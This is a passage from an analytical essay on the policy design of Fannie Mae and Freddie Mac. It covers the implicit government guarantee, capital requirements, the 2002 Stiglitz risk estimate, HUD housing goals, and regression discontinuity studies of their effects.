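One choice is to make the guarantee explicit and charge for it. Since 1990 federal law has required the budget to record the expected lifetime cost of a loan guarantee when the government commits to it, so Congress would see the cost and have to vote on it. Lucas and McDonald's premiums, applied to the companies' liabilities at the end of 2005, come to about $3.7 billion a year, more than a third of that year's pre-tax profit. American Banker's *Fannie, Freddie owe taxpayers for their guarantee* describes a recent proposal to charge the companies partly according to risk, as the government does for deposit insurance. It also reports an estimate by Edward Pinto and Alex Pollock, two longtime critics of the companies, that the government's backing was worth $9 billion in 2024, about a quarter of the companies' pre-tax profits.

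The guarantee is hard to price. Serious economists have put its cost at $200 million and at $65 billion, and the companies will always argue for the low end. The premium would also have to rise as a company's capital fell, when it could least afford to pay more. Phaup suggested selling some of the government's backing competitively to find out what firms would pay for it.

An explicit guarantee can also be narrower than an implicit one. Phaup's version would cover mortgage-backed securities from any firm that accepted the same regulation as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In return, Congress would repeal the two companies' special privileges and declare that the government does not back their future corporate debt. The companies would lose the cheap funding for their portfolios, and competition might lower mortgage rates by the 5 basis points that they were keeping on securities. Taxpayers would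 still guarantee much of the mortgage market, however, and regulators would have more firms to supervise.

Congress could also grant no privileges at all. Phaup argued in 1996 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already connected local mortgage lenders with national bond markets, as Congress created them to do. About 30 private firms were by then doing the same for jumbo loans without a subsidy. By the disputed estimates, conforming borrowers would pay 7 to 25 basis points more. Granting no privileges is the cleanest choice for a new enterprise, though it leaves Congress with less to offer in exchange for public duties. For an existing enterprise the change is risky, and Phaup warned that abruptly repealing the charters could shock financial markets. Repeal may also fail to end the implied guarantee, because creditors of a company large enough to damage the economy will expect a rescue whether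 or not it has a charter. A drafter who grants no privileges therefore has to keep the company small enough to fail or make its failure manageable.

Congress chose an ambiguous middle course for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, an implicit guarantee, and the Trump administration has promised to keep it in its immediate plans for them. Its attractions are mostly political. Mortgage rates fall a little, no cost appears in the budget, and the government keeps the legal right to refuse payment. Doubt about a rescue should also make creditors more careful, but they lent to the two companies at lower rates than to any AAA-rated private firm, so whatever doubt they had did little to restrain borrowing.

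An ambiguous guarantee also creates problems. Lucas and McDonald point out that because the budget records nothing for the guarantee, lawmakers have less reason to strengthen supervision. Passmore warns that the subsidy could end suddenly if investors lost confidence in the government's backing, perhaps when the companies most needed to borrow. More convincing official denials of the guarantee may not help. Bhanot, Lien and Quijano (2008) modeled a guarantee that investors were unsure about and found that a higher chance of the government refusing to pay can increase the government's expected cost. One plausible reason is that doubtful creditors charge more, which makes the companies more likely to fail, and the government may still end up paying. In their model, capping the companies' portfolios reduced the government's risk more effectively than investors' doubt did.

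## Setting capital rules and limits on growth

The implied guarantee gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a reason to grow quickly and to use as little of their shareholders' money as the law allowed. The law required very little, and for most of the period before 2008 it did not limit their size.

### Why guaranteed debt rewards growth

A company with guaranteed debt can grow without paying more to borrow. Its shareholders earn the difference between the mortgage rate and the borrowing rate on every dollar of mortgages it adds, even when the added risk costs more than that difference.

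A hypothetical company has $2.5 billion of capital, earns 6 percent on mortgages and borrows at 5 percent. Its managers can hold either $50 billion or $100 billion of mortgages. In a good year nobody defaults, and in a bad year defaults cost 6 percent of the mortgages' value.

| | $50 billion of mortgages | $100 billion of mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Debt | $47.5 billion | $97.5 billion |
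| Good year: shareholders' profit | $625 million | $1,125 million |
| Bad year: company's total loss | $2,375 million | $4,875 million |
| Bad year: shareholders' part of the loss | $2,375 million | $2,500 million |
| Bad year: creditors' or government's part | Nothing | $2,375 million |

Doubling the company adds $500 million to the shareholders' profit in a good year but only $125 million to their loss in a bad one, because they can't lose more than their capital.

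If the chance of a bad year is one in five, the smaller company's shareholders gain an average of $25 million and the larger company's gain $400 million. Yet the second $50 billion of mortgages has an expected loss of $100 million, because it earns an average of 4.8 percent after defaults and costs 5 percent to finance. The shareholders still gain an average of $375 million from it because the guarantor bears an expected loss of $475 million.

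Creditors without a guarantee would stop this growth by charging the larger company about 61 basis points more to cover their expected losses. Its shareholders could then expect to lose $75 million, so the managers would do better to stay at $50 billion.

A valuable charter also discourages growth of this kind. A company that would just survive a bad year at its original size would fail if it had doubled. If staying in business is worth more than about $1.9 billion to the shareholders, a one-in-five chance of losing that value outweighs the $375 million gain from doubling. Competition weakens this restraint by reducing the profits that a failed company would give up. In *Emerging Competition and Risk-Taking Incentives at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, Frame and White identified mortgage purchases by the Federal Home Loan Banks and revised capital rules for large banks as likely sources of new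 competition.

### The 1992 minimums

The larger company in the example holds only the 2.5 percent capital that the 1992 Act required for mortgages in the portfolio. Congress set that minimum and the 0.45 percent minimum for guaranteed securities in the statute, so OFHEO could not change them. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, a New York Fed study by Frame, Fuster and colleagues (2015), describes the minimums as very low. OFHEO could set a second, risk-based requirement, but Congress had prescribed much of its design.

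Banks needed more. The international standard of the time, Basel I, required capital of 8 percent of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, so a bank with $100 of them needed $4.00 of capital. Securities from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had a weight of 20 percent, according to Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002), in *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*. A bank could therefore pass its $100 of mortgages to Fannie Mae, take back securities made from the same loans, and need only

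$100 × 20% × 8% = $1.60.

Fannie Mae needed $0.45 for its guarantee, which brought the total to $2.05.

The exchange cut the capital required against the same $100 of mortgages by about half, from $4.00 to $2.05. Even $2.05 overstates the protection against defaults, because the bank's $1.60 absorbed none of those losses unless Fannie Mae failed. The capital directly behind the loans therefore fell to Fannie Mae's 45 cents. Frame and colleagues note that the bank rules encouraged some banks to make this exchange.

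Several arguments supported requiring less capital of the two companies than of banks. Fannie Mae's loans came from the whole country, whereas a bank's borrowers may all depend on one local industry. In a foreword to the paper by Stiglitz and colleagues, a Fannie Mae executive pointed out that the bank standard ignored interest-rate risk. OFHEO's risk-based requirement included it. By 2002, private mortgage securities with either of the two highest credit ratings also had the same 20 percent risk weight. But spreading loans across the country protects a lender only when some regions do well while others do badly.

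### How the portfolios grew

The two companies' mortgage portfolios grew by about 21 percent a year between 1990 and 2003. Frame and colleagues attribute the companies' rapid and profitable growth in the 1990s to an expanding mortgage market, new strategies, managers' better understanding of how to use cheap debt, and the low capital requirements of 1992. Fannie Mae's shares did no better than the stock market in the 1970s and 1980s, but both companies' shares did much better than the market in the 1990s. The timing fits the view that low capital requirements encouraged growth, though their effect cannot be separated from that of the other three factors on timing alone.

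The larger portfolios brought more interest-rate risk, and the companies could lose whichever way rates moved. When rates rose, they had to pay more to replace their debt, as Fannie Mae did around 1980. When rates fell, homeowners refinanced. Suppose a family replaces a $300,000 mortgage at 6 percent with one at 4 percent. Fannie Mae gets its money back early, but it may still owe 5 percent for years on the $292,500 it borrowed. If it buys the new mortgage, it collects $12,000 a year in interest and pays its bondholders $14,625.

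Both companies tried to limit this risk. They issued bonds that they could repay early and used interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a rate that changes with the market. They had to adjust these positions whenever rates moved, and they were big enough for their trades to affect prices. When rates fell, they had to buy long-term securities or enter equivalent swaps to replace the mortgages they expected borrowers to repay early, and this buying could push rates down further. Frame and colleagues report that this hedging seems to have magnified shocks to the Treasury and derivatives markets in the early 2000s. According to the Cato Institute, a rise in Fannie Mae's exposure to interest rates in 2002 added to political concern about how well the government was regulating the companies.

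Between 2004 and 2006, after the accounting scandals at both companies, OFHEO limited the size of their portfolios and required extra capital. In early 2008 it removed the limits and reduced the extra capital requirement so that the companies could support a mortgage market that private investors were leaving. In the year to mid-2008 the two companies added more than $600 billion of mortgage risk. Relaxing a capital rule in a slump is sensible when a company has built up a surplus in good years, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had only a small cushion and were already losing money.

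The government returned to limits on size when it rescued the companies. Under the rescue terms, each had to shrink its portfolio by at least 10 percent a year from 2010 until it was below $250 billion, and in 2012 the Treasury raised the rate to 15 percent. Frame and Tracy explain that policymakers considered the combined $1.5 trillion in portfolios dangerous to the financial system and not central to the companies' mission.

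But a limit on the portfolio does not limit the whole enterprise. The two companies' share of single-family mortgage debt, including guarantees, rose from 40 percent in 2007 to 47 percent in 2013. An earlier limit would not have been enough to save them, because the losses that ruined them came mainly from defaults on mortgages they had guaranteed. Before 2008 most critics worried about the portfolios and interest rates, but the 1992 law's 0.45 percent capital requirement for guarantees proved more dangerous than its requirement for the portfolios.

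### How little capital there was

The two companies' capital was consistently less than 4 percent of their assets, according to Frame and colleagues. That ratio leaves out securities that the companies guaranteed but other investors held. In mid-2008, when their combined capital was $54.1 billion, these securities were about twice as large as the companies' own assets, so including them would make the ratio much lower.

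| What the ratio counts, June 2008 | Assets or exposure | Capital | Exposure per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' own assets | $1.8 trillion | $54.1 billion | About $33 |
| Assets and guarantees | $5.5 trillion | $54.1 billion | About $102 |
| Assets and guarantees, with capital excluding deferred tax assets | $5.5 trillion | $15.1 billion | About $364 |

Deferred tax assets are reductions in future tax bills. They have value only to a company that expects taxable profits, and bank regulators would not have counted Freddie Mac's toward its capital. Without them, its capital was minus $5.5 billion.

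The second ratio is the best guide to default risk, since the companies had promised to cover defaults on mortgages they guaranteed as well as those they owned. At that ratio, losses of 1 percent would have used up all their reported capital. Both companies still exceeded the statutory minimum, which had its own definition of capital. Frame and colleagues also cite evidence from Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the companies had set aside too little for future defaults.

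### The one-in-500,000 estimate

In March 2002 Fannie Mae published the paper by Joseph Stiglitz, who had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, and his colleagues. The paper put the chance of a shock large enough to threaten Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at less than one in 500,000.

The estimate relied on OFHEO's new risk-based capital test, which simulated a ten-year economic disaster. In the test, interest rates rise or fall by up to 6 percentage points in the first year and stay there, while mortgages nationwide default as badly as the worst regional group on record, which was loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. Lenders lost 9.4 percent of the value of those loans over ten years. Each company needed enough capital to stay solvent in every quarter of the disaster, plus another 30 percent to cover management and operational failures.

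Stiglitz and colleagues reasoned that if a company had enough capital to survive the test, only a shock at least as severe could make it insolvent, so its chance of insolvency was no higher than the chance of such a shock. To estimate that chance, they used past interest rates and loan losses to simulate three million possible futures. Starting from recent conditions, the simulations produced 65 futures with the test's initial fall in interest rates, none with its initial rise, and none that met all the test's conditions.

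At odds of one in 500,000, guaranteeing $1 trillion of debt has an expected cost of $2 million. The paper acknowledged that its estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten. Even a tenfold error, applied to the $5.4 trillion of obligations the companies had by 2008, raises the expected cost to only $108 million. The Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into the companies.

The first mistake was to count a simulation as dangerous only if interest rates and loan losses both reached the test's levels and stayed there. Severe loan losses can ruin a mortgage company even when interest rates are stable. The authors thought that looking at interest rates alone would overstate the danger. It does overstate the chance of the full test scenario, but it is a poor guide to the chance of insolvency, and in 2008 the companies failed without a 6-point swing in rates.

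The paper's counts show how much this definition mattered. When the simulations could start from any past conditions, 29,709 of the three million, or about 1 percent, had the test's fall in rates followed by nine more years of low rates. No simulation met the next condition, that short-term and long-term rates keep a particular relationship to each other, within 10 percent, for those nine years, so the count fell to zero before loan losses were considered.

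Stiglitz and colleagues also tried a simpler version, with only the initial change in rates and the test's loan losses, and again found no cases. This result depended on how they had modeled loan losses, the weakest part of the study. They had monthly interest rates going back to 1958, and their simulations drew on the actual surprises in that record, including the rare large ones. Their loan loss figures were annual and went back only to 1983. They assumed that each year's losses depended on the previous year's losses, interest rates and a random surprise from a normal distribution, which makes extreme surprises very rare.

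This model did not include house prices. The loan losses came from a long period in which national prices were stable or rising, so the data did not show what a national fall would do. When prices fall everywhere, many borrowers in every region owe more than their houses are worth, and a lender's profits in one state no longer offset its losses in another. The authors knew their loss data were thin and repeated the calculation with losses about half as severe as the test's. The results barely changed, but the data still included no national fall in prices.

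Their argument also depended on OFHEO's test being accurate. OFHEO (2002) announced in the first results, for March 2002, that Fannie Mae needed $20.2 billion in capital and had $26.3 billion, while Freddie Mac needed $5.7 billion and had $21.4 billion. OFHEO quoted its director calling the test "a success". Freddie Mac's requirement was very small for a company supposed to survive ten years of heavy defaults. It was less than 1.5 percent of the $392 billion portfolio the company had held in 2000, and that portfolio did not include its guarantees.

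Congress had also told OFHEO to assume that the companies would do no new business during the test's ten years. GAO (2002) and CBO (2003) had to report to Congress on whether this assumption made sense. It was a poor fit for companies whose purpose was to keep buying mortgages in a slump. The defaults that later hurt them most were on loans made from 2005 to 2008, after Stiglitz and colleagues wrote. Later tests could include those loans only once the companies had bought or guaranteed them.

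The authors stated their main conditions and warned that very rare events are hard to analyze. Some of their other arguments have held up better. They noted that without Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, large banks would probably hold much of the same risk and would also expect a rescue. They also predicted that the companies would need help only in a severe housing downturn, when the government would have to intervene in the mortgage market anyway.

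Anyone drafting capital rules should be suspicious of an estimated chance of failure as low as one in 500,000, whatever method produced it. Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of being right and a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, and that the company has a one-in-twenty chance of failing if the model is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then at least one in 2,000, or 250 times the paper's upper limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so capital needs to cover that too.

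### Capital rules since 2020

FHFA, which replaced OFHEO in 2008, proposed a new capital rule in 2018 and revised the proposal in May 2020. *FHFA Releases New Capital Rule for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2020), an article from the homebuilders' trade association NAHB, reports that the revised version would have required the two companies to hold $243 billion in capital if it had applied in 2019. That is about four and a half times the capital they reported in mid-2008. The final rule, issued later that year, required $300 billion or more by one estimate.

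The new rule gives different kinds of business different risk weights, as bank rules do. FHFA can change these weights itself, whereas only Congress could change the 1992 minimums. In February 2023 it proposed several changes, reported in ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA proposes changes to regulatory capital framework for Fannie, Freddie* (2023). One would multiply the risk weight on loans for certain government-subsidized apartment buildings by 0.6, so that a loan needing $10 million of capital would need $6 million. Another would apply when one company guarantees a pool that includes the other's securities. According to the Journal, those securities would get a 50 percent conversion factor and a 5 percent risk weight. For $100 million of the other company's securities, that means $2.5 million of weighted assets and, at the banks' 8 percent ratio, $200,000 of capital. The requirement is low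 because the other company has already guaranteed the securities, but both companies could fail in the same housing slump, as they did in 2008.

Fannie Mae's net worth was $116.5 billion at the end of June 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and Freddie Mac (2026) reported $78 billion. Their combined net worth was about two-thirds of $300 billion. By the end of September, Fannie Mae's net worth was $119.6 billion, or 2.9 percent of its $4.1 trillion mortgage business. Freddie Mac's June net worth was 2.1 percent of its $3.7 trillion mortgage portfolio. Both percentages are well above the 1 percent of mid-2008.

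Regulators use a stricter measure, common equity tier 1 capital, which consists mainly of ordinary shareholders' money and retained profits. By this measure, Fannie Mae's capital was still minus $30 billion at the end of September, according to Once (2026), in *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year*. Its net worth is higher mainly because it includes the preferred shares that the Treasury received in the rescue, which the stricter measure excludes. Those shares can absorb losses before bondholders do, but taxpayers then bear the losses. Fannie Mae earned $14.4 billion in 2025, as Fannie Mae (2026) reported. At that pace, it would need about two years to bring the measure up to zero, unless the Treasury gave up its preferred shares or exchanged them for common stock.

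Investors have an interest in a lower capital requirement. In July 2026, one predicted that FHFA would soon revise the rule and that the change might make a public sale of the companies' shares more valuable (Sinnock, 2026, *GSE capital rule revamp plan coming soon, investor predicts*).

### Whether more capital raises mortgage rates

The main objection to a high capital requirement is that homebuyers pay for it. Shareholders expect a higher return than bondholders because they take the first losses. Suppose shareholders want 12 percent before tax and bonds cost 5 percent. Raising the capital behind a $300,000 mortgage from 1 percent to 4 percent replaces $9,000 of debt with shareholders' money and adds $630 a year, or 21 basis points, to the cost. Fannie Mae's average guarantee fee on new single-family loans was 53.8 basis points in the third quarter of 2026, so the fee would have to rise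 by about two-fifths to recover the full cost. That increase could cancel most or all of the 7 to 25 basis points that the implied guarantee is thought to take off mortgage rates.

That calculation overstates the cost because it assumes that shareholders still want a 12 percent return after the company has become much safer. If they would accept 10 percent, the extra cost falls to $390 a year, or 13 basis points. Taxpayers were also already bearing part of this cost. If the government charged a fair price for its guarantee, a company with little capital would pay a higher premium, and its mortgages would lose much of their price advantage. Because the government has not charged for the guarantee in that way, mortgages look cheaper when the company holds little capital.

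A more practical worry is that lenders will send their loans wherever the capital requirement is lowest. If Fannie Mae needed more capital than a bank for the same mortgage, banks would keep more of their loans and the financial system would be no safer. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior federal regulators, unanimously supported the 2020 proposal but noted that it required much less capital than banks needed, according to NAHB's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Supports FHFA Capital Proposal* (2020).

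More capital may also keep mortgages available in a crisis. When the market for private mortgage securities froze in 2007, the gap between jumbo and conforming loan rates widened from about 25 to 100 basis points. Conforming loans stayed cheaper because investors expected the government to back the two companies. A company with enough capital could keep buying mortgages through a slump with less help from taxpayers. In return, borrowers would pay slightly higher rates in ordinary years.

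In October 2000 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promised to issue subordinated debt, bonds whose holders are paid only after other creditors. This looked like a cheap supplement to capital because the bondholders would have reason to watch the companies closely and demand higher rates for more risk. But they would have that reason only if they expected to lose money when a company failed. In 2008 the Treasury's rescue money ranked below the subordinated debt, so it protected those bondholders too.

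## Giving a shareholder-owned company a public mission

The directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac answered to both shareholders and Congress. Shareholders expected a profit, while Congress expected the companies to keep mortgage money available everywhere and, from 1992, to devote set shares of their business to lower-income borrowers and neighborhoods. The charters allowed lower-income lending to earn less than other business but did not specify how much profit the directors should give up for it.

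### When profit and mission conflicted

For much of the companies' history, buying more mortgages served both duties. In August 2007, as private investors fled the mortgage market, Fannie Mae's chief executive, Daniel Mudd, asked OFHEO to relax the limit on the company's portfolio. *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, recounts that Mudd cited the charter's duty to provide liquidity and stability. Fannie Mae's executives also saw a chance to make money, and its chief business officer recalled that "it was a good time to buy." Competitors had dropped out, so the company could charge higher guarantee fees and pay less for loans.

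OFHEO's director, James Lockhart, at first refused to allow a larger portfolio, noting that Fannie Mae could still guarantee mortgages without buying them. Fannie Mae could therefore have done part of its public duty without expanding its portfolio, but holding mortgages was more profitable than guaranteeing them.

The companies' duties to their shareholders and to their public mission conflicted in 2008, when both companies needed more capital to keep supporting the mortgage market. Selling new shares at a low price is costly for existing owners. Suppose a company with 600 million shares must raise $6 billion. At $60 a share, it sells 100 million new shares and the existing owners keep 86 percent of the company. At $10 a share, it has to sell 600 million, and they keep half.

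Fannie Mae raised new capital that spring. Freddie Mac had also promised to, but in August its chief executive, Richard Syron, told investors that doing so at current prices "could be quite dilutive to our shareholders". Lockhart suspected another reason, that Freddie Mac's lawyers feared lawsuits if it sold shares before publishing its quarterly results. Even so, directors of any ordinary company would be right to consider dilution, and Congress had left the decision to raise capital with people who had a duty to consider it.

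Fannie Mae's public mission gave its managers a public justification for growth that they also wanted for private reasons. But cheap guaranteed debt and low capital requirements would have rewarded risk-taking even in a company with no public mission. An analysis that a White House economist forwarded to the Treasury in March 2008 therefore went too far in calling Fannie Mae's losses "a logical consequence" of its dual mandate.

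### How the housing goals worked

The 1992 Act left HUD to set the level of the housing goals. Each goal was a percentage of all the homes that a company's purchases financed in a year (Bolotnyy 2012, *The Government-Sponsored Enterprises and the Mortgage Crisis*). HUD compared a borrower's income with the median for the surrounding area. It did the same for neighborhoods, using the Census Bureau's small districts, called census tracts.

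| | Low- and moderate-income goal | Special affordable goal | Underserved areas goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted | Borrower's income no higher than the area median | Borrower's income up to 60% of the median, or up to 80% in a tract that was also at or below 80% | Tract income up to 90% of the median, or up to 120% if minorities were at least 30% of residents |
| Goal in 1996 | 40% | 12% | 21% |
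| Goal in 2001 | 50% | 20% | 31% |
| Goal in 2005 | 52% | 22% | 37% |
| Goal in 2008 | 56% | 27% | 39% |
| Fannie Mae's result in 2008 | 54% | 26% | 42% |
| Freddie Mac's result in 2008 | 52% | 23% | 39% |

The percentages come from *Did Affordable Housing Legislation Contribute to the Subprime Securities Boom?* (Ghent, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study.

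One loan could count toward all three goals. Suppose the area's median income is $60,000, and a family earning $45,000 buys a house in a tract where the median is also $45,000. Both incomes are 75 percent of the area median, so the loan qualifies for every goal. If a family earning $130,000 buys the house next door, that loan still counts toward the underserved areas goal. Loans on apartment buildings were especially useful, because a single loan could finance dozens of qualifying homes. The companies could also earn credit by buying securities backed by qualifying loans.

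A company can meet a percentage goal by buying fewer loans that don't qualify. Suppose it finances 1,000 homes, of which 480 qualify, and the goal rises to 52 percent. It can finance 84 more qualifying homes, which makes 564 out of 1,084, or 77 fewer homes that don't qualify, which makes 480 out of 923. The second way helps no lower-income family. The charters limited this tactic by requiring the companies to be willing to buy any eligible loan.

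HUD could require a company that missed a feasible goal to submit a plan for meeting it. That power mattered little before 2008, because by HUD's count the companies' only miss through 2007 was in 2002, when Freddie Mac fell 0.002 percent short of its goal for underserved areas. Bhutta (2009), in *GSE Activity and Mortgage Supply in Lower-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, suggests that the real penalty for missing a goal might have been bad publicity and an eventual loss of support in Congress. In 2008 both companies missed the two goals based on borrowers' incomes. By the end of that year FHFA was running both companies, so shareholders' fear of losing political support no longer mattered much.

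It is hard to tell how demanding the goals were. In 2004 Fannie Mae beat the underserved areas goal by 11 percentage points, but in 2007 it beat the low- and moderate-income goal by only one. The companies' qualifying purchases also tended to rise before the goals did. HUD may have been setting goals to match what the companies were already doing, or the companies may have been preparing for increases they expected. In 2004 HUD said it wanted the next year's goals to make the companies stretch.

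### The move into riskier loans

Private firms were meanwhile taking business from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Richmond Fed's *The Last Big Housing Finance Reform* reports that the two companies' share of the market for turning mortgages into securities fell from 50 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2006. Much of the private firms' growth was in subprime loans and "Alt-A" loans, which lenders marketed as sound except for limited paperwork on the borrower's income or assets.

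Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took on more of this risk by loosening the standards for loans they guaranteed and by buying securities that private firms had made from subprime and Alt-A loans. Among the loans behind their own securities, the share with a down payment of less than 20 percent rose from 12 to 23 percent between 2003 and 2007. When they bought private firms' securities, they generally bought the senior pieces, whose owners collect before other investors do.

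Published figures for the companies' purchases of private mortgage securities conflict. Bhutta, citing OFHEO, puts the peak at $221 billion in 2005, when the companies also bought $951 billion of mortgages directly. The Richmond Fed reports a rise from about $68 billion in 2002 to almost $300 billion in 2006. Bhutta's figure is probably better because it comes from the regulator's report to Congress. On either figure, the companies were among the largest buyers. Ghent and colleagues estimate that they bought about a quarter of the senior pieces.

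By the end of 2007, Fannie Mae's loans to borrowers with low credit scores were more than seven times its reported capital, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Its Alt-A loans and securities were more than six times its capital, and its loans without full documentation were more than ten times. These categories overlap, so the multiples can't be added, but the failure of a modest fraction of the loans in any one category could have ruined the company.

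The people involved gave different reasons for the shift. NCRC's *Don't Blame the Affordable Housing Goals for the Financial Crisis* (2018), a compilation by an advocacy group for lending in poorer neighborhoods, reproduces the Commission's summary of their testimony. Mudd and other Fannie Mae executives described a "mix" of motives: winning back market share, satisfying lenders, meeting shareholders' demands for profit, and meeting the housing goals. Armando Falcon, a former director of OFHEO, testified that the companies wanted profit and market share, and that any help with the goals was a by-product. Freddie Mac had said in 2008 that its losses "could have been even lower" without the goals.

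Each of these witnesses had a reputation to protect, which gave the executives a reason to blame Congress for the bad loans and Falcon, a former regulator, a reason to blame the executives' greed. The timing gives some support to Falcon. The companies' purchases of private securities were growing quickly between 2001 and 2004, when HUD did not change the goals. The companies were also losing market share from 2003, which gave them a strong commercial reason to follow their competitors. But they could see the 2005 increase in the goals coming, so the timing doesn't rule out the goals as one motive.

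### The dispute over who caused the crisis

Peter Wallison, one of the Commission's ten members, refused to sign its report and wrote a dissent of about 100 pages. He called government housing policy the "sine qua non" of the financial crisis, meaning that the crisis would not have happened without it. He argued that the groups the goals favored included too few safe borrowers, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to accept weaker loans to meet rising targets. In his view, their huge demand lowered lending standards across the market and pushed up house prices, and the weak loans defaulted when prices fell.

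Wallison relied on loan counts by Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae. Many official tallies counted a loan as subprime only if the lender or the security's issuer called it that. Pinto also counted loans with features that make default more likely, such as a low credit score. By his count, risky loans were far more common, and Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other federal bodies or programs held or backed most of them.

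Pinto was right that a label is a poor measure of risk. The counts are weak because they group very different loans together. A borrower with a low credit score, a large down payment and a fixed interest rate is a much safer customer than one with the same score, no down payment and no proof of income.

The Commission's majority answered by comparing loans to borrowers with similarly low credit scores. It found that loans in private securities were far more likely to be seriously delinquent than those Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed. It concluded that the two companies contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause, that they had followed Wall Street into risky lending, and that the housing goals had played only a marginal part.

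SEC staff later found a similar gap among loans that met a strict standard regulators proposed in 2011. The rate of serious delinquency was six times higher for such loans in private securities than for those the two companies had bought. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies' loans were as risky as the private market's, although loans that look alike on paper can differ in ways the data don't record.

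This comparison is more useful for answering Wallison's argument about the wider crisis than for explaining the companies' own collapse. Fannie Mae had so little capital behind its guarantees that it could fail at default rates far below those in private securities.

### Comparing neighborhoods on either side of a cutoff

Several economists used the goals' sharp cutoffs to try to determine which risky loans the companies would have bought without the goals, since counting the loans cannot show this. If an area's median income is $60,000, a tract with a median income of $53,900 counts toward the underserved areas goal, while a tract at $54,100 normally does not. The two tracts are otherwise almost the same, so if lending jumps just below the cutoff, the goal is the likely cause.

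In its simplest form, this method, called regression discontinuity, fits the equation

Y = α + βX + τD + ε.

Y is the outcome, such as the number of loans, and X is the tract's relative income. D is 1 if the tract qualifies for the goal and 0 if it does not, and ε covers everything else. The term βX accounts for gradual changes in lending as tract income rises. τ is the size of the jump at the cutoff, which is the estimated effect of the goal.

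Bhutta's 2012 study shows why the comparison has to be narrow. Between 1997 and 2002, the two companies bought about 10 percent fewer loans in tracts up to five points below the cutoff than in tracts up to five points above it, because the tracts below it, which qualified for the goal, were poorer. Bhutta then compared about 2,200 tracts within two points of the cutoff, adjusting for earlier lending and other differences. Among these, the companies bought about 4 percent more loans where the goal applied, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5 to 8 percent.

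The total number of loans the companies could buy rose by 3.4 percent, or about 23 per tract over six years. If the effect was the same in all tracts between 70 and 90 percent of the area median, the goal produced about 160,000 of 4.7 million loans. Bhutta also tested the method at points where no goal applied and found two unexplained jumps, so even this small effect is somewhat uncertain.

In 2005 HUD switched to newer census data, and some tracts qualified for the first time. Purchases grew about ten percentage points more in these tracts than in others, but the difference was only about two points close to the cutoff, which suggests that the higher goals had a weaker effect than the overall gap implies. The effect was larger, at nearly 6 percent, only in tracts whose relative income had fallen just below the cutoff. Bhutta found no sign of a jump in subprime lending.

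Bhutta's data left out loans that the companies bought more than a year after the lender made them. Bolotnyy used HUD records that included these loans and found similar results, with increases of 0 to 3 percent for 1996 to 2002 and 2.5 to 5 percent for 2005 and 2006.

Ghent and colleagues examined the loans at the center of the dispute, those that private firms packaged into subprime and Alt-A securities. Their sample was 722,157 adjustable-rate mortgages made in California and Florida between 2004 and 2006. They tested the cutoffs for all three housing goals and for the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. They found no jump in the number of loans at the neighborhood cutoffs. Once they allowed for differences between loans, no cutoff significantly affected interest rates. The effects on default were small and went in both directions. Loans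 in tracts just below the 90 percent line were about two percentage points more likely to default, while loans to borrowers just below the median income were about two points less likely.

The borrowers in the sample had an average stated income of $102,320, and only 27 percent had incomes low enough to count toward the low- and moderate-income goal, which was 52 percent in 2005. Buying a typical batch of these loans would have moved Fannie Mae further from that goal. Many of the stated incomes were probably inflated, but a lender trying to help Fannie Mae meet its goals would have had reason to understate them. The loans did better on the neighborhood goal, since more than half were in lower-income tracts. A HUD study also found that the companies tended to choose securities with a high share of qualifying loans.

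Ghent and colleagues also read 100 prospectuses for private mortgage securities. Forty-seven described pools containing only loans small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, which suggests the sellers had the two companies in mind. None mentioned the housing goals. A buyer could have worked out which loans counted toward the goals, but sellers usually advertise what their customers want.

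Avery and Brevoort's main measure in *The Subprime Crisis* (2015) was the share of mortgage borrowers in each urban tract who were at least 90 days behind on a payment at the end of 2008. That share fell gradually as neighborhoods got richer. In data they released with an earlier version of the paper, it was 11.0 percent in tracts at 61 percent of the area's median income and 10.1 percent in tracts at 67 percent. If the goals had caused reckless lending, delinquency should have been distinctly higher just below the cutoff than just above it, but they found no significant harmful effect there. They also checked whether places where lenders sold more loans to the two companies had fared worse, and concluded that neither the goals nor the 1977 law played a significant role in the crisis.

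### What the cutoffs cannot reveal

A cutoff study compares cases just above and just below a threshold, so it misses anything that affects both. Suppose Fannie Mae responded to the goals by accepting smaller down payments nationwide. Poorer buyers have less saved, so the change would bring in more of them and improve the company's performance on the goals. But the increase would be spread smoothly across incomes, with no jump at 90 percent of the median. Bhutta and Bolotnyy would find almost no effect, even though the goals had changed the company's standards nationwide.

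The two studies also tested the goal that was easiest to meet. The goals based on borrowers' incomes came closer to forcing the companies to change their behavior in the mid-2000s. Ghent and colleagues tested those goals, but only for loans in private securities. By the Richmond Fed's figures, however, guarantees accounted for $181 billion of the $232 billion in capital that the companies lost.

The goals may also have had political effects that comparisons of neighborhoods cannot measure. Ghent and colleagues accept that the goals could have given the companies political cover for buying risky securities and helped persuade regulators to allow loans with little documentation. Legislators may have hesitated to restrain risky lending because they feared reducing the supply of affordable housing.

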